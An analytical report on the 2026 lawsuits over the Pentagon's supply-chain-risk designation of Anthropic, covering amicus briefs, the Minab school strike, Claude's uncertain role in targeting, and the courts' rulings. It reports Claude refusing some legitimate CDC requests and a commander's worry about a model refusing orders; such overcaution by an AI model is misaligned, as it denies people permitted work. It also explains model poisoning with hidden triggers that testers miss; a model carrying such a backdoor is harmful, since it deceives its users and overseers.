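In March the groups accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of "already jointly committing war crimes". In June they were more careful in places, writing of the Pentagon's "apparent war crimes" and saying that Anthropic was "potentially facilitating" mass war crimes. But in one heading they still stated as fact that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology to violate international law.

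The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) put the civilian death toll at over 1,200 in mid-March. In June the groups cited estimates from early April of more than 3,600 dead, including over 1,700 civilians, and suggested that Claude's errors might partly explain the number of civilian deaths. The totals can't show this, because they include people killed by Israeli forces and the groups offered no comparison with a similar campaign fought without AI.

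Anthropic's own court papers were more useful to these critics. The company had said that Claude could not responsibly carry out lethal tasks without human oversight. It had also said that the models it supplied to the Pentagon were "instructed to assume" that users were acting under lawful authority. A model that assumes its users are acting lawfully relies on them to check that they are, so the danger is greater when they are hurried.

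When the groups filed in March, Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law complained that Anthropic's limits still allowed mass surveillance of noncitizens in the United States. The June brief mentions domestic surveillance only in a footnote, where the groups said they had significant concerns but would not address them.

Their request hardly changed between March and June. In March they wanted any decision to emphasize the humanitarian and human rights law that binds both sides. In June they asked Lin to "explicitly remind both parties" of the legal limits on using AI. They did not ask her to cancel the designation, uphold it, or stop the military from using Claude. Lydia de Leeuw of SOMO, which joined in June, said in Tech Justice Law's announcement that the court had a role in signaling "what is at stake".

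Even this modest request fit the case poorly. Lin had written in March that the lawsuit was not about the "public policy question" of AI in war. The groups replied that she could not define the parties' rights without stating the legal limits on those rights. But whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech does not depend on whether an airstrike in Iran was legal. Neither side had asked Lin to rule on the strikes, and no victim of the strikes was a party.

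The groups' argument could also have helped the government. If Claude was contributing to war crimes, the public had an interest in the Pentagon removing it quickly, and the designation was supposed to remove it. The groups did not draw this conclusion. They objected to the Pentagon's methods, which could have continued with another company's model.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The dead included an estimated 120 children. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths in all, while the groups' June brief gives 175. According to the brief, a preliminary American investigation found that the United States had hit the school with a Tomahawk missile.

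Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei in June whether Claude had played a part in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Amodei said. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said it had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, a principle "that was obeyed here". Amnesty International USA quoted a blunter version, "a human made that final call, not Claude".

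The Next Web objected that if Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, he could not know that it had obeyed the principle. He could reasonably have inferred this from how Maven normally works, but that is an assumption about one strike based on general practice.

Amodei's answer also did not address the groups' main point. They accepted that American officers made the final decisions but argued that this was not enough. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned in the same Bloomberg article that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare does not specify how long a person must look at a target or what they must check.

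Amodei also defended the wider use of Claude in the war. He said that AI made the United States stronger and that strength deters wars, such as a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. On how to use it, he said, "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers". So he was claiming a veto over two uses of Claude and no say over the rest, which is much less than some of Anthropic's admirers and critics thought the company was claiming.

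The Pentagon said little about the strike. Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March, and Trump later said the strike was not done "on purpose". According to Amnesty, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon released its investigation. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

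Details reached the press in September. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, the military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.

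International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) has a misleading headline, because the article's summary also lists old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm as factors. The database error was at least seven years old, and officers working without AI could have made the same mistake.

Still, the reports support part of the groups' case. In June the groups had warned that a model might accurately summarize outdated data without identifying it as unreliable, and gave the school as an example. Staff who wrongly expect software to catch old information have less reason to look for it themselves. The reports offer less support for the groups' claim about speed, because none of them establishes how long anyone spent reviewing the target.

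Claude's role is still unknown. In March the journalist Karen Hao said on Science Friday that officials thought AI was probably not to blame. By October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. But Maven uses several AI tools, so the recommendation did not necessarily come from Claude. EconoTimes also reported that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that David Petraeus, a retired general, believed a human had made the final decision.

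Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported. This could work, since software that compared the database with recent satellite images might well have detected a soccer field at a supposed military site. But it could also make the original problem worse if officers came to trust the second system as much as they had trusted the first.

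### Dobrygowski on who should decide

Dobrygowski leads the cybersecurity legal team at the security company Sophos and teaches at Columbia University. Dobrygowski (2026) wrote on 14 April, in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, that to many people Amodei looked like Martin Luther facing an inquisition. The essay treats the dispute as a question of who decides what is right and wrong when the military uses AI, and Dobrygowski did not want Amodei to be the one deciding.

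Dobrygowski argued that technology executives used to promise that their products would end hunger or defeat oppression, and now make moral claims. Sam Altman spoke of saving humanity from a catastrophe, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke of saving Western civilization. Dobrygowski attributed the change to a loss of public trust. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, only 44% of respondents worldwide expected businesses to use AI in ways they approved of. The Pew Research Center found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades, while 35% expected a negative one.

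If people no longer believe promises about technology, a reputation for morality becomes valuable. Dobrygowski saw executives competing for that reputation, and noted that Anthropic and Palantir still did business together despite their apparent differences.

This account of the executives' incentives is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what any of them believes, because an executive with sincere principles would have the same incentive to talk about them. Dobrygowski partly accepted this point, writing that it was "too easy" to dismiss the disputes as marketing and that the moral questions mattered even if the executives were cynical.

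Dobrygowski argued in the essay that the choices built into a technology are hard to reverse once it becomes widespread, and feared that a few executives and investors would set the moral rules for AI before anyone else had a say. Dobrygowski therefore wanted the public to decide, partly through regulation by elected governments, and added that religious leaders and advocacy groups have thought about technology and morality for much longer than chief executives have.

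This conclusion is hard to apply to the lawsuits. Voters had elected the government that demanded the "all lawful uses" term, so officials could quote Dobrygowski against Anthropic. The government's supporters made a similar argument. The answer has to be that a law passed after public debate is different from a demand one department makes in contract talks. That distinction is sensible, but Dobrygowski did not draw it, and the essay doesn't explain what a company should do while Congress has passed no law.

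Dobrygowski was also too optimistic in writing that right and wrong are "intuitive to most people". Many people would agree that AI should not kill civilians, but there would be much less agreement about whether to ban an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. A legislature would have to settle that disagreement.

Dobrygowski also described the coalition imprecisely, writing that Anthropic's stand for safeguards had "spurred" its supporters to act. That fits the AI employees and the theologians, but not Microsoft or the trade associations, which avoided endorsing the two restrictions.

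Dobrygowski also mistakenly wrote that Anthropic had won a "temporary stay" in California. Lin had granted a preliminary injunction, which a law firm's article on Mondaq describes correctly, noting that the government appealed. The only stay Lin had granted by then helped the government by briefly delaying her injunction.

### The charge that Anthropic's stand was marketing

Anthropic gained customers from the dispute. Fortune reported that by 2 March Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as users boycotted OpenAI over its Pentagon contract. The Washington judges later remarked on Anthropic's commercial gains.

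The rise in Claude downloads after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February does not show that Anthropic planned it. When he refused, the company knew that it risked losing its contract and being designated a supply chain risk, but it could not have known how many people would download Claude in response. It had also kept the two restrictions in its contract terms before the dispute became public, when they could do little for its reputation. Anthropic may still have expected to benefit from looking principled, but refusing was a risky way to seek publicity.

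Some critics found the stand hypocritical. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asked why, if Anthropic opposed lethal autonomous weapons, the military had used Claude to attack Iran with them. The evidence does not show that the weapons used were autonomous. A missile that officers launch at a target they chose is not autonomous in the sense of Anthropic's restriction, even if AI suggested the target. The article's title refers to Claude's answers to questions about the war, which are poor evidence because Claude has no access to military records of its use and, as the magazine itself observed, muddled its facts.

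The Next Web called Anthropic's position "structurally contradictory", because the company refused autonomous weapons while its model was part of a system used to strike 13,000 targets. But opposing weapons that no person controls is consistent with supporting strikes that a person approves, and Amodei openly held both views.

A fairer complaint is that the publicity made the restrictions seem broader than they were. Someone who downloaded Claude in March because Anthropic had stood up to the Pentagon might not have known that Central Command was using it that same week to help find targets in Iran. Batt made a similar point for the four groups, saying that "Anthropic's meager restrictions" should not "set the bar".

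Other human rights advocates were more impressed. The Institute for Human Rights and Business called the company's stand "noteworthy" in *Anthropic’s line in the sand* (2026), published on the day the four groups filed in March. It wrote that at least one major developer was trying to define in advance what it would and would not do. The two assessments are compatible, because the institute was crediting Anthropic for setting limits at all, while the four groups judged those limits against the laws of war.

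### Opposing the punishment without endorsing the company

Anthropic's supporters had a good reply to most of these doubts. A person can object to an unlawful punishment without approving of whoever receives it. If the government closed a chemical plant because its owner had criticized the president, an environmental group could oppose the closure and still sue the plant for polluting a river.

The free speech groups were in the best position to defend Anthropic while doubting its sincerity. EFF objected to the government forcing a private company to change its product and punishing it for refusing, and neither objection depends on Anthropic's motives. In June, FIRE and its partners argued that upholding Anthropic's rights would protect all Americans. The First Amendment protects political positions even when people take them to become popular, so proof that Amodei's statement was marketing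 would not have justified retaliation.

The reply is also compatible with what the four human rights groups wanted, since they never argued that the government had treated Anthropic lawfully. Lin could cancel the designation, and another court could later decide whether the Pentagon's strikes were legal.

Some supporters could not rely fully on this reply, because they had defended more than Anthropic's legal rights. The theologians said they did not support the company in general but praised its limits, and the AI employees called the concerns behind those limits legitimate. These supporters could still answer that a limit on fully autonomous weapons is worth having even if it does not address other dangers.

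The four groups' criticism applied more strongly to Microsoft, because they saw the military's use of Claude as part of the problem and Microsoft was defending that use, at least for a time. It told Lin that removing the model too quickly could hamper American troops. When Microsoft asked to file on 10 March, the war in Iran was in its second week.

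## The government's case and the America First Policy Institute

The human rights groups thought that Anthropic restricted the Pentagon too little, while the Pentagon objected to any restriction beyond the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the contract talks, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. Government lawyers later dropped some of those reasons and developed others. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outsider to file a brief for the government in Washington, made the simpler argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

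### Michael's memorandum

Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown during the talks, from a "potentially manageable" negotiation into "an unacceptable national security threat". Lin quoted the key passage in the final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It describes four stages:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law did.
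2. It claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
3. It used the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing terms clearly allowed.

Michael based the second complaint on a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the restriction would otherwise have no exceptions, but to a commander it is still a veto. If dozens of armed speedboats attacked a warship and the crew could fire fast enough only by letting an AI model choose the targets, the captain couldn't wait for Anthropic to answer a call.

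There is less evidence for the fourth complaint. An unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the task's legality or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, a planner who hears that a supplier is asking questions about an operation in progress has some reason to worry about future operations.

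Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about the Pentagon's version, but it shows that Claude's training can interfere with legitimate government work.

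The Pentagon had not previously treated the two restrictions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March. Michael's case therefore depended on a breakdown of trust in the last weeks of the talks, and part of his evidence for that breakdown was Anthropic's public statements.

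The government's lawyers denied that this made the designation a punishment for speech. They argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, and that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if speech were the problem. The second argument has some force, but it also weakens the security case, because a department that believed a supplier might sabotage its weapons would probably not keep seeking a contract with that supplier.

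Michael was also an odd choice to assess the risk, because he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon rules give the job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over assessments involving AI after a reorganization in 2025. His office may well have had more expertise, but an assessment by someone outside the talks would have been more convincing.

### Whether Anthropic could change Claude

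Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he told Lin it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

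Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's business with governments, replied in a sworn declaration that the company could do none of this once it had delivered a model. A delivered model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it off or see what users type. The Pentagon's version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers then test the new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

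The government dropped the claim about interference during an operation. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only updates. When both sides later asked for final judgment, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier, as technology, than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Their remaining concern was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train a future version of Claude to act on the company's own moral and policy judgments.

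Poisoning is technically possible. Training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and no one can read them the way a programmer reads code. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a prompt mentions a certain country, and then to give subtly bad advice. Researchers have built models with such hidden triggers in experiments. Testers will miss the flaw unless they happen to include the trigger. If the trigger appeared in one in a million ordinary prompts, a tester who tried 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of encountering it.

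Ramasamy's description of the testing therefore doesn't fully answer the government. But the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its own audit of Claude had found anything malicious. OpenAI or Google could also poison a model, so the government had to show that Anthropic was more likely to do it. Anthropic's open refusal suggests it was less likely, because a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract without objecting.

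The fear of poisoning is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic could have escaped the designation by accepting the "all lawful uses" term, but signing would not have removed its ability to tamper with the next model. The government could reply that signing would have shown respect for the military's authority, but that would offer little reassurance about a company suspected of planning sabotage.

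One version of the argument that persuaded the Washington judges doesn't depend on anything secret. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, and Amodei has said this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". The September opinion in *Anthropic* also mentions tasks the company has disabled, such as making biological weapons. The judges noted in their April order in *Anthropic* that the Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards. A commander could worry that such a model will refuse an order at a bad moment, even without suspecting malice.

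This concern is more realistic than poisoning and easier to address, because testers can give a model realistic military requests and see whether it refuses. It also applies to some degree to every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse certain things. The two restrictions that caused the dispute, by contrast, existed only in Anthropic's contract terms.

### Thayer's argument about accountability

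The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on it in the near future. But someone would still have had to decide what counted as mass surveillance, or how much human control kept a weapon from being fully autonomous, and the government did not want Anthropic to make those decisions.

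Thayer made this the center of the brief. The America First Policy Institute is a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, so its support was unsurprising. It filed its brief on 23 April, about two weeks before the government filed its own. Leigh Ann O'Neill, the institute's chief legal officer, summarized the argument as follows: Voters choose the president, who is responsible for the officials who run the armed forces. A company that becomes part of military systems while reserving a say over lawful uses takes some of that power without being elected. The government may therefore treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns.

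Suppliers set limits on military equipment all the time. An engine maker, for example, might warn that its engine is unsafe above a certain temperature, but an air force can ignore the warning in an emergency and accept the risk. The Pentagon could not ignore Anthropic's restriction without breaking the terms of use, and this difference is the best reason to take Thayer's argument seriously.

O'Neill weakened the case by writing that Anthropic "later objected" to certain uses, as if it had changed the rules after the military came to depend on Claude. But accountable officials had bought Claude with both restrictions in place, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked to change the terms.

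The argument is also less convincing for surveillance than for weapons. Voters can punish officials only for what they find out about, and surveillance programs are usually secret.

### What the argument can justify

Thayer's principle plainly supports ending the contract, because a supplier that has left has no say over military operations.

It also gives some support to excluding Anthropic from military systems. Canceling the direct agreement could have left the two restrictions in force wherever the Pentagon got Claude through other companies, because those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage terms. The government's lawyers said that ordinary purchasing powers would not solve this problem. Lin replied that Michael had never mentioned the problem, and cited a rule that limits subcontracting with companies banned from government work. But that rule has an exception for off-the-shelf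 commercial products, which might have covered some versions of Claude, so the government's argument was stronger than Lin allowed.

The Pentagon could have dealt with the problem more directly by extending Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" language to AI inside other products. That would have kept out every model with extra restrictions, whoever made it, without declaring anyone a security risk. The section 4713 designation apparently requires a contractor to stop using Claude Code to write a payroll program. Thayer's principle doesn't explain why, because such work gives Anthropic no influence over a battle.

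The principle does not support the Hegseth directive's ban on all business with Anthropic, and the government also retreated from the ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the San Francisco court that contractors could use Claude even in work for other federal agencies. It also said the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. By the summer the government had conceded that no statute authorized the wider ban and had stopped defending it.

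An elected president has a good claim to decide what software the government buys, but an argument about who controls military operations doesn't explain why the presidential directive required the Federal Housing Finance Agency to stop using Claude.

### Partial agreement with Lin

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The next day, Thayer (2026) agreed with her in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Thayer also accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a company that wanted the benefits of a place in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

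These concessions narrow the dispute. If Anthropic was free to decline the work, it did nothing wrong by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the remaining complaint is that it wanted to stay while refusing. Anthropic did want to keep the business. It had also offered to leave, but the government insisted on a six-month transition, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

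Thayer also wrote that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk "even without an intent to sabotage". The government had instead told Lin that it feared deliberate poisoning. Thayer's theory is closer to what happened, because Anthropic did put conditions on Claude's use. But like the broad reading of section 4713, it could apply to almost any software supplier.

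### Why so few outsiders filed for the government

The institute probably filed alone in Washington partly because the government needed less help. Outside briefs are most useful for describing the public interest, which the Justice Department already claims to represent. Anthropic's rivals stood to gain from the designation, but they had little reason to defend a power that the Pentagon might later use against them.

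The Pentagon also lost some natural allies through the way it acted. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted the courts to respect the Pentagon's supply chain powers but still filed in support of Anthropic. Other Pentagon sympathizers spoke up outside court, including Eastman (2026), who welcomed the September ruling in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, published on the conservative website Legal Insurrection.

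The imbalance in outside briefs is weak evidence of public opinion, because people choose whether to file and many of Anthropic's supporters go to court regularly. It also did not predict the result in Washington, where the government won with only one outside brief on its side.

The absence of retired commanders on the government's side is more informative, because they would know whether a supplier's restrictions endanger an operation. None filed a brief in Washington supporting the government, and the retired officers who did file there supported Anthropic. This is still limited evidence, because officers who already disliked the administration had more reason to file than those who agreed with it and expected the government's lawyers to make the case.

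## What the two courts did with the briefs

Judge Rita Lin cited outside briefs in both her main rulings in San Francisco as evidence that the government's actions had hurt others besides Anthropic. The judges in Washington admitted twelve briefs supporting the company but cited none when they refused a stay in April. Anthropic won most of its claims before Lin in August and lost in Washington in September. The briefs can't explain the different results, because most of the groups had filed in both courts.

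| Ruling | Briefs before the court | What the judges did with them |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 26 March: preliminary injunction granted | 11 for Anthropic, 1 for neither side | Cited retired officers, AI employees and ACT on harm to the public |
| Washington, 8 April: stay refused | 12 for Anthropic | Admitted all, cited none |
| San Francisco, 27 August: final judgment, mostly for Anthropic | At least 6 for Anthropic, 1 for neither side | Cited the trade associations and 38 AI employees |
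| Washington, 25 September: section 4713 designation upheld | 15 for Anthropic, 1 for the government | Listed all 16 at the start of the opinion |

### The March hearing and the injunction

Lin admitted the first briefs in a one-page order and told both sides to put any response to them in their own filings. The government therefore had a chance to dispute the groups' claims about harm.

At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer refused to accept an order against the Hegseth directive's ban on commercial activity, saying only that the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban by late August, so contractors had to decide whether to rely on the government's concession that the ban had no legal effect or follow the defense secretary's published order.

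Lin granted the preliminary injunction two days later. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found Anthropic would probably succeed on three grounds: retaliation for its speech, lack of fair procedure, and violations of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quoted her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that section 3252 lets officials brand an American company a potential adversary.

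In the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin used the briefs when she considered the public interest. She accepted the accounts of harm given by the retired officers, the AI employees and ACT, the app developers' association.

Lin did not cite the Catholic scholars on this point. Their brief was mostly about whether certain uses of AI are wrong, a question she didn't need to answer to decide whether suspending the government's orders would harm the public.

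Lin worded the injunction to avoid the strongest objection to it. It restored the situation on 27 February, before the two directives, and left the government free to do anything it could lawfully have done that day. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed on 2 April, the day the injunction took effect, but never asked for an emergency stay. Lin held this against the government in August, pointing out that it had lived with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

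### The April order in Washington

The twelve briefs supporting Anthropic's request for a stay totaled about 46,500 words, roughly nine times the length of the company's own motion. In a four-page statement explaining why they denied the stay, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao mentioned none of the briefs.

According to the April order in *Anthropic*, the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but that harm was "relatively contained" and mostly financial. The judges quoted Dario Amodei's public assurance that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers. They also cited an article in Digiday, a media and marketing trade publication, which suggested that refusing the Pentagon might be the best marketing money Silicon Valley had spent in years. The judges were evidently willing to consider outside material about the dispute's effects, which makes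 it more noticeable that they did not mention the briefs.

On the other side, they weighed the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during a war. They wrote that a stay would make the military keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor", directly or through contractors. They cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 decision upholding the president's travel restrictions, for the rule that courts do not lightly override security judgments.

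The judges described the harm as falling on "a single private company". The trade associations and ACT had told them that it also fell on other contractors and small developers, and the retired officers had said it would weaken the military. These effects bear on the public interest, so the judges left out part of Anthropic's case. Including them might not have changed the result, because the software firms' lawyers had described compliance costs without sworn evidence or figures, and those costs would have been a weak answer to a warning about an ongoing war.

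The judges also considered only Anthropic's own freedom to speak. They found no sign that the company had stopped speaking out during the lawsuit, so they treated the alleged retaliation as a financial injury. The AI employees had warned that people at other companies would stay silent. That warning helps prove retaliation, because the test is how an ordinary speaker would react, but it is less useful for judging what Anthropic will lose in the next few months.

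The Washington judges probably knew of Lin's injunction, because Anthropic sent them a letter about new legal authorities on the evening of 26 March, hours after she issued it. In April the judges wrote that they had found no precedent "shedding much light" on the questions before them. This was defensible, since Lin had interpreted a different statute, but her order was still a useful practical example because it blocked the government's actions while leaving the Pentagon free to drop Claude lawfully. The Washington judges could have considered a stay on similar terms. That would have weakened their point about an unwanted vendor, though Claude might then have stayed in other contractors' products for longer.

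They did agree to hear the case quickly, and asked both sides to address three questions:

- whether the court had the power to review the designation yet,
- whether the government had taken any specific purchasing action against Anthropic, and
- whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked before or after delivery.

The employees of OpenAI and Google build similar models, so they could have addressed the last question by explaining what a developer can and can't do to a model that a customer already holds. But the brief they filed two weeks later was exactly as long as their March brief, so they evidently added little or nothing on the subject. The trade associations did use their April brief to argue that the court could review the designation immediately.

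### The argument in May

On 19 May, the judges allowed each side one lawyer and 15 minutes, so no one spoke for the amici. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Henderson was more critical of the Pentagon. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quoted her as saying, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness."

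Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels. Several of Anthropic's supporters had made the same complaint.

The earlier briefs became less useful as the case changed. On 21 May the judges asked both sides for more argument. In June they added Anthropic's second petition, which challenged the Pentagon's decision on reconsidering the designation. Both sides filed further briefs in July and August, although Henderson had objected to the extra round.

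The docket lists no outside brief about the June decision. All fifteen groups supporting Anthropic had filed in April, so none had addressed the Pentagon's latest reasons when the court ruled on both petitions.

### Lin's final judgment

In the San Francisco case, meanwhile, both sides had agreed that Lin could make a final decision on the written record without a trial, as Parloff noted in an account of the hearing. Lin issued a 59-page judgment on 27 August.

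Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used outside briefs in two places in her ruling. The first was her account of the facts, where she quoted the trade associations' report that their members had faced "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and noted their fear that the government could treat them the same way. She then quoted the 38 AI employees, who said the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology.

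Lin cited the same two briefs again when she considered whether the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, which is part of the retaliation test. She wrote that "several amicus briefs" supported Anthropic on this. But the government did not dispute that part of the test, so Anthropic would have won on it even if neither group had filed.

The briefs were more useful to Lin when she decided on a permanent injunction, which the government did oppose. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic was still speaking freely and had become more valuable. Lin replied that this was because her first injunction had protected the company for five months. She found that without a new injunction, the deterrent effect on speech would keep growing and harm the general public. For this she referred back to the passage that quoted both briefs. Anthropic had shown what it could lose itself, but the employees'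 brief was better evidence that other people would keep quiet.

Lin placed the groups' statements under the heading "The Undisputed Facts", although lawyers had written both briefs and nobody had sworn to their contents. The section 4713 designation, which was not before her, probably caused some of the disruption that the associations described.

She had better evidence from Anthropic. Contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated in a declaration that it could lose half or more of its revenue from defense-related clients. The trade associations' brief mainly showed that the disruption went beyond Anthropic's customers.

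### The briefs Lin did not cite

Lin did not mention the June briefs from ACT, the 149 former judges, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, or the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and its partners. She also did not cite the March briefs from Microsoft, the retired officers or the Catholic scholars. She had relied on ACT in March, when she was deciding only on temporary relief.

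The human rights groups that supported neither side had asked Lin to remind both Anthropic and the Pentagon of the legal limits on using AI in war, but her judgment contains no such reminder.

Lin also avoided the most ambitious free speech theory, the argument by FIRE and its partners that Claude's answers express Anthropic's views. She based the retaliation claim on what Anthropic had told the Pentagon and the public about its restrictions, and did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against the company's viewpoint. She therefore did not have to decide whether an AI model's output is speech.

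The government employees' union had compared Anthropic's treatment with the administration's treatment of federal unions. But by August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Lin, had rejected the unions' own retaliation claim, so Lin had to explain why the two cases bore "no resemblance" to each other. She wrote that the order against the unions contained no retaliatory language, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put their complaints about Anthropic's attitude into the directives themselves.

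### Arguments that match without a citation

Much of Lin's legal reasoning resembles what Anthropic's supporters had written. She held that section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and not at open disagreement over contract terms, which was the central argument of law professor Alan Rozenshtein's March brief. Like the former national security officials, she relied on the Supreme Court's census decision to conclude that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Like FIRE and its partners, she used the National Rifle Association's case to conclude that government pressure on business relationships can violate the First Amendment.

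None of this shows that the briefs influenced Lin. A lawyer would naturally draw each argument from the text of the statute or a well-known precedent, and Anthropic's own lawyers had good reason to make the same arguments. FIRE's group and Lin both quoted Emil Michael's complaint that Anthropic chose to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon, but Lin had Michael's memorandum and could have taken the quotation directly from it.

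The Foundation for American Innovation and its allies made the best case to the Washington judges that officials never seriously considered milder measures. Lin reached the same conclusion about section 3252, but the group is not on record as having filed in her court, so she may not have taken the argument from its brief. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were unavailable. Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered them, and his six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion that the law requires.

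Better evidence of influence would be a fact or an argument that a judge could have found only in an outside brief. The employees' account of their own profession comes closest, and Lin cited it. The briefs may also have made it easier for her to rule against the Pentagon, because retired officers and former officials had said that doing so would not endanger the country, though her ruling would not show that kind of influence.

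### How Lin explained the ruling

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. She ruled against the government mainly because it had not shown that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had kept quiet. Once a plaintiff shows that speech was a substantial reason for a punishment, the government must prove that it would have acted anyway, not just that it could have.

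The government argued that it was reacting to Anthropic's position in the talks. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had imposed the same two restrictions for two years, and that the private emails stayed respectful. She found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin thought this referred to public pressure, because the company's private conduct had been mild and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

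This reading is reasonable, but strong-arming could also mean refusing to supply a product the military already depends on unless it accepts the seller's terms. A judge who read the phrase that way would have less evidence that the government was punishing speech.

The speed of the decision also helped Anthropic. Michael finished the risk memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court case in which officials had also started with a result in mind, but those officials had spent six weeks reconsidering. The only earlier document the government offered in support was a contractor's report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth had threatened the designation. Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks in it.

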